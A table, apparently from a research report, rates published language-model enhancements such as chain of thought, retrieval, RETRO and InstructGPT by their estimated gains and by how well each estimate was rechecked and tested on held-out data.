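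| Enhancement and estimated gain | Same model family | Pair or curve | Independent recheck | Test held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval on MMLU, 3–7 | Yes | Curve, five models | Mixed: an earlier study found less | Yes, after a check for overlap |
| Flan instruction tuning, 1–6 | Yes | Curve, two models at a time | Direction only | Yes |
| Reasoning examples instead of plain answers, mostly 1–6 | Yes | Curve, five models | Direction only | Unclear |
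| Majority voting, ~2 | No | Curve, two models | Yes: 2.1 on MMLU | No further training |
| Chain of thought, >9 | Yes | Curve, two models | Lower: mostly 1.2–2 | No further training |
| Solved examples in the prompt, >26 | Yes | Pair | No | No further training |
| Verifier, >26 | Yes | Pair | No | New problems, same collection |
| Feedback on each step, ~8 | Roughly | Curve, two models | No | New problems, same collection |
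| AlphaCode's methods, ~6 | Yes | Pair | No | New problems, same collection |
| Self-written puzzles, >22 | Yes | Pair | No | New puzzles, same collection |
| Minerva's scientific text, >67 on MATH | Yes | Pair | No | Unclear |
| InstructGPT, >130 on human preference | Yes | Pair | No | New customers, similar requests |
| WebGPT, >13 | Yes | Pair, all with the browser | No | New questions, same forum |
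| Reasoning training, ~10 | Assumed | Curve | Partial: a reanalysis of the same data | Unclear |
| RETRO, >43 | Yes | Pair | Lower on other tests | No: text overlapped |
| Toolformer, >20 | No | Pair | No | Yes |
| Orca, ~10 | No | Pair, compute guessed | No | Unclear |
| LATS on HumanEval, >10 | Same developer, compute guessed | Pair | Failed: the order reversed | No further training |
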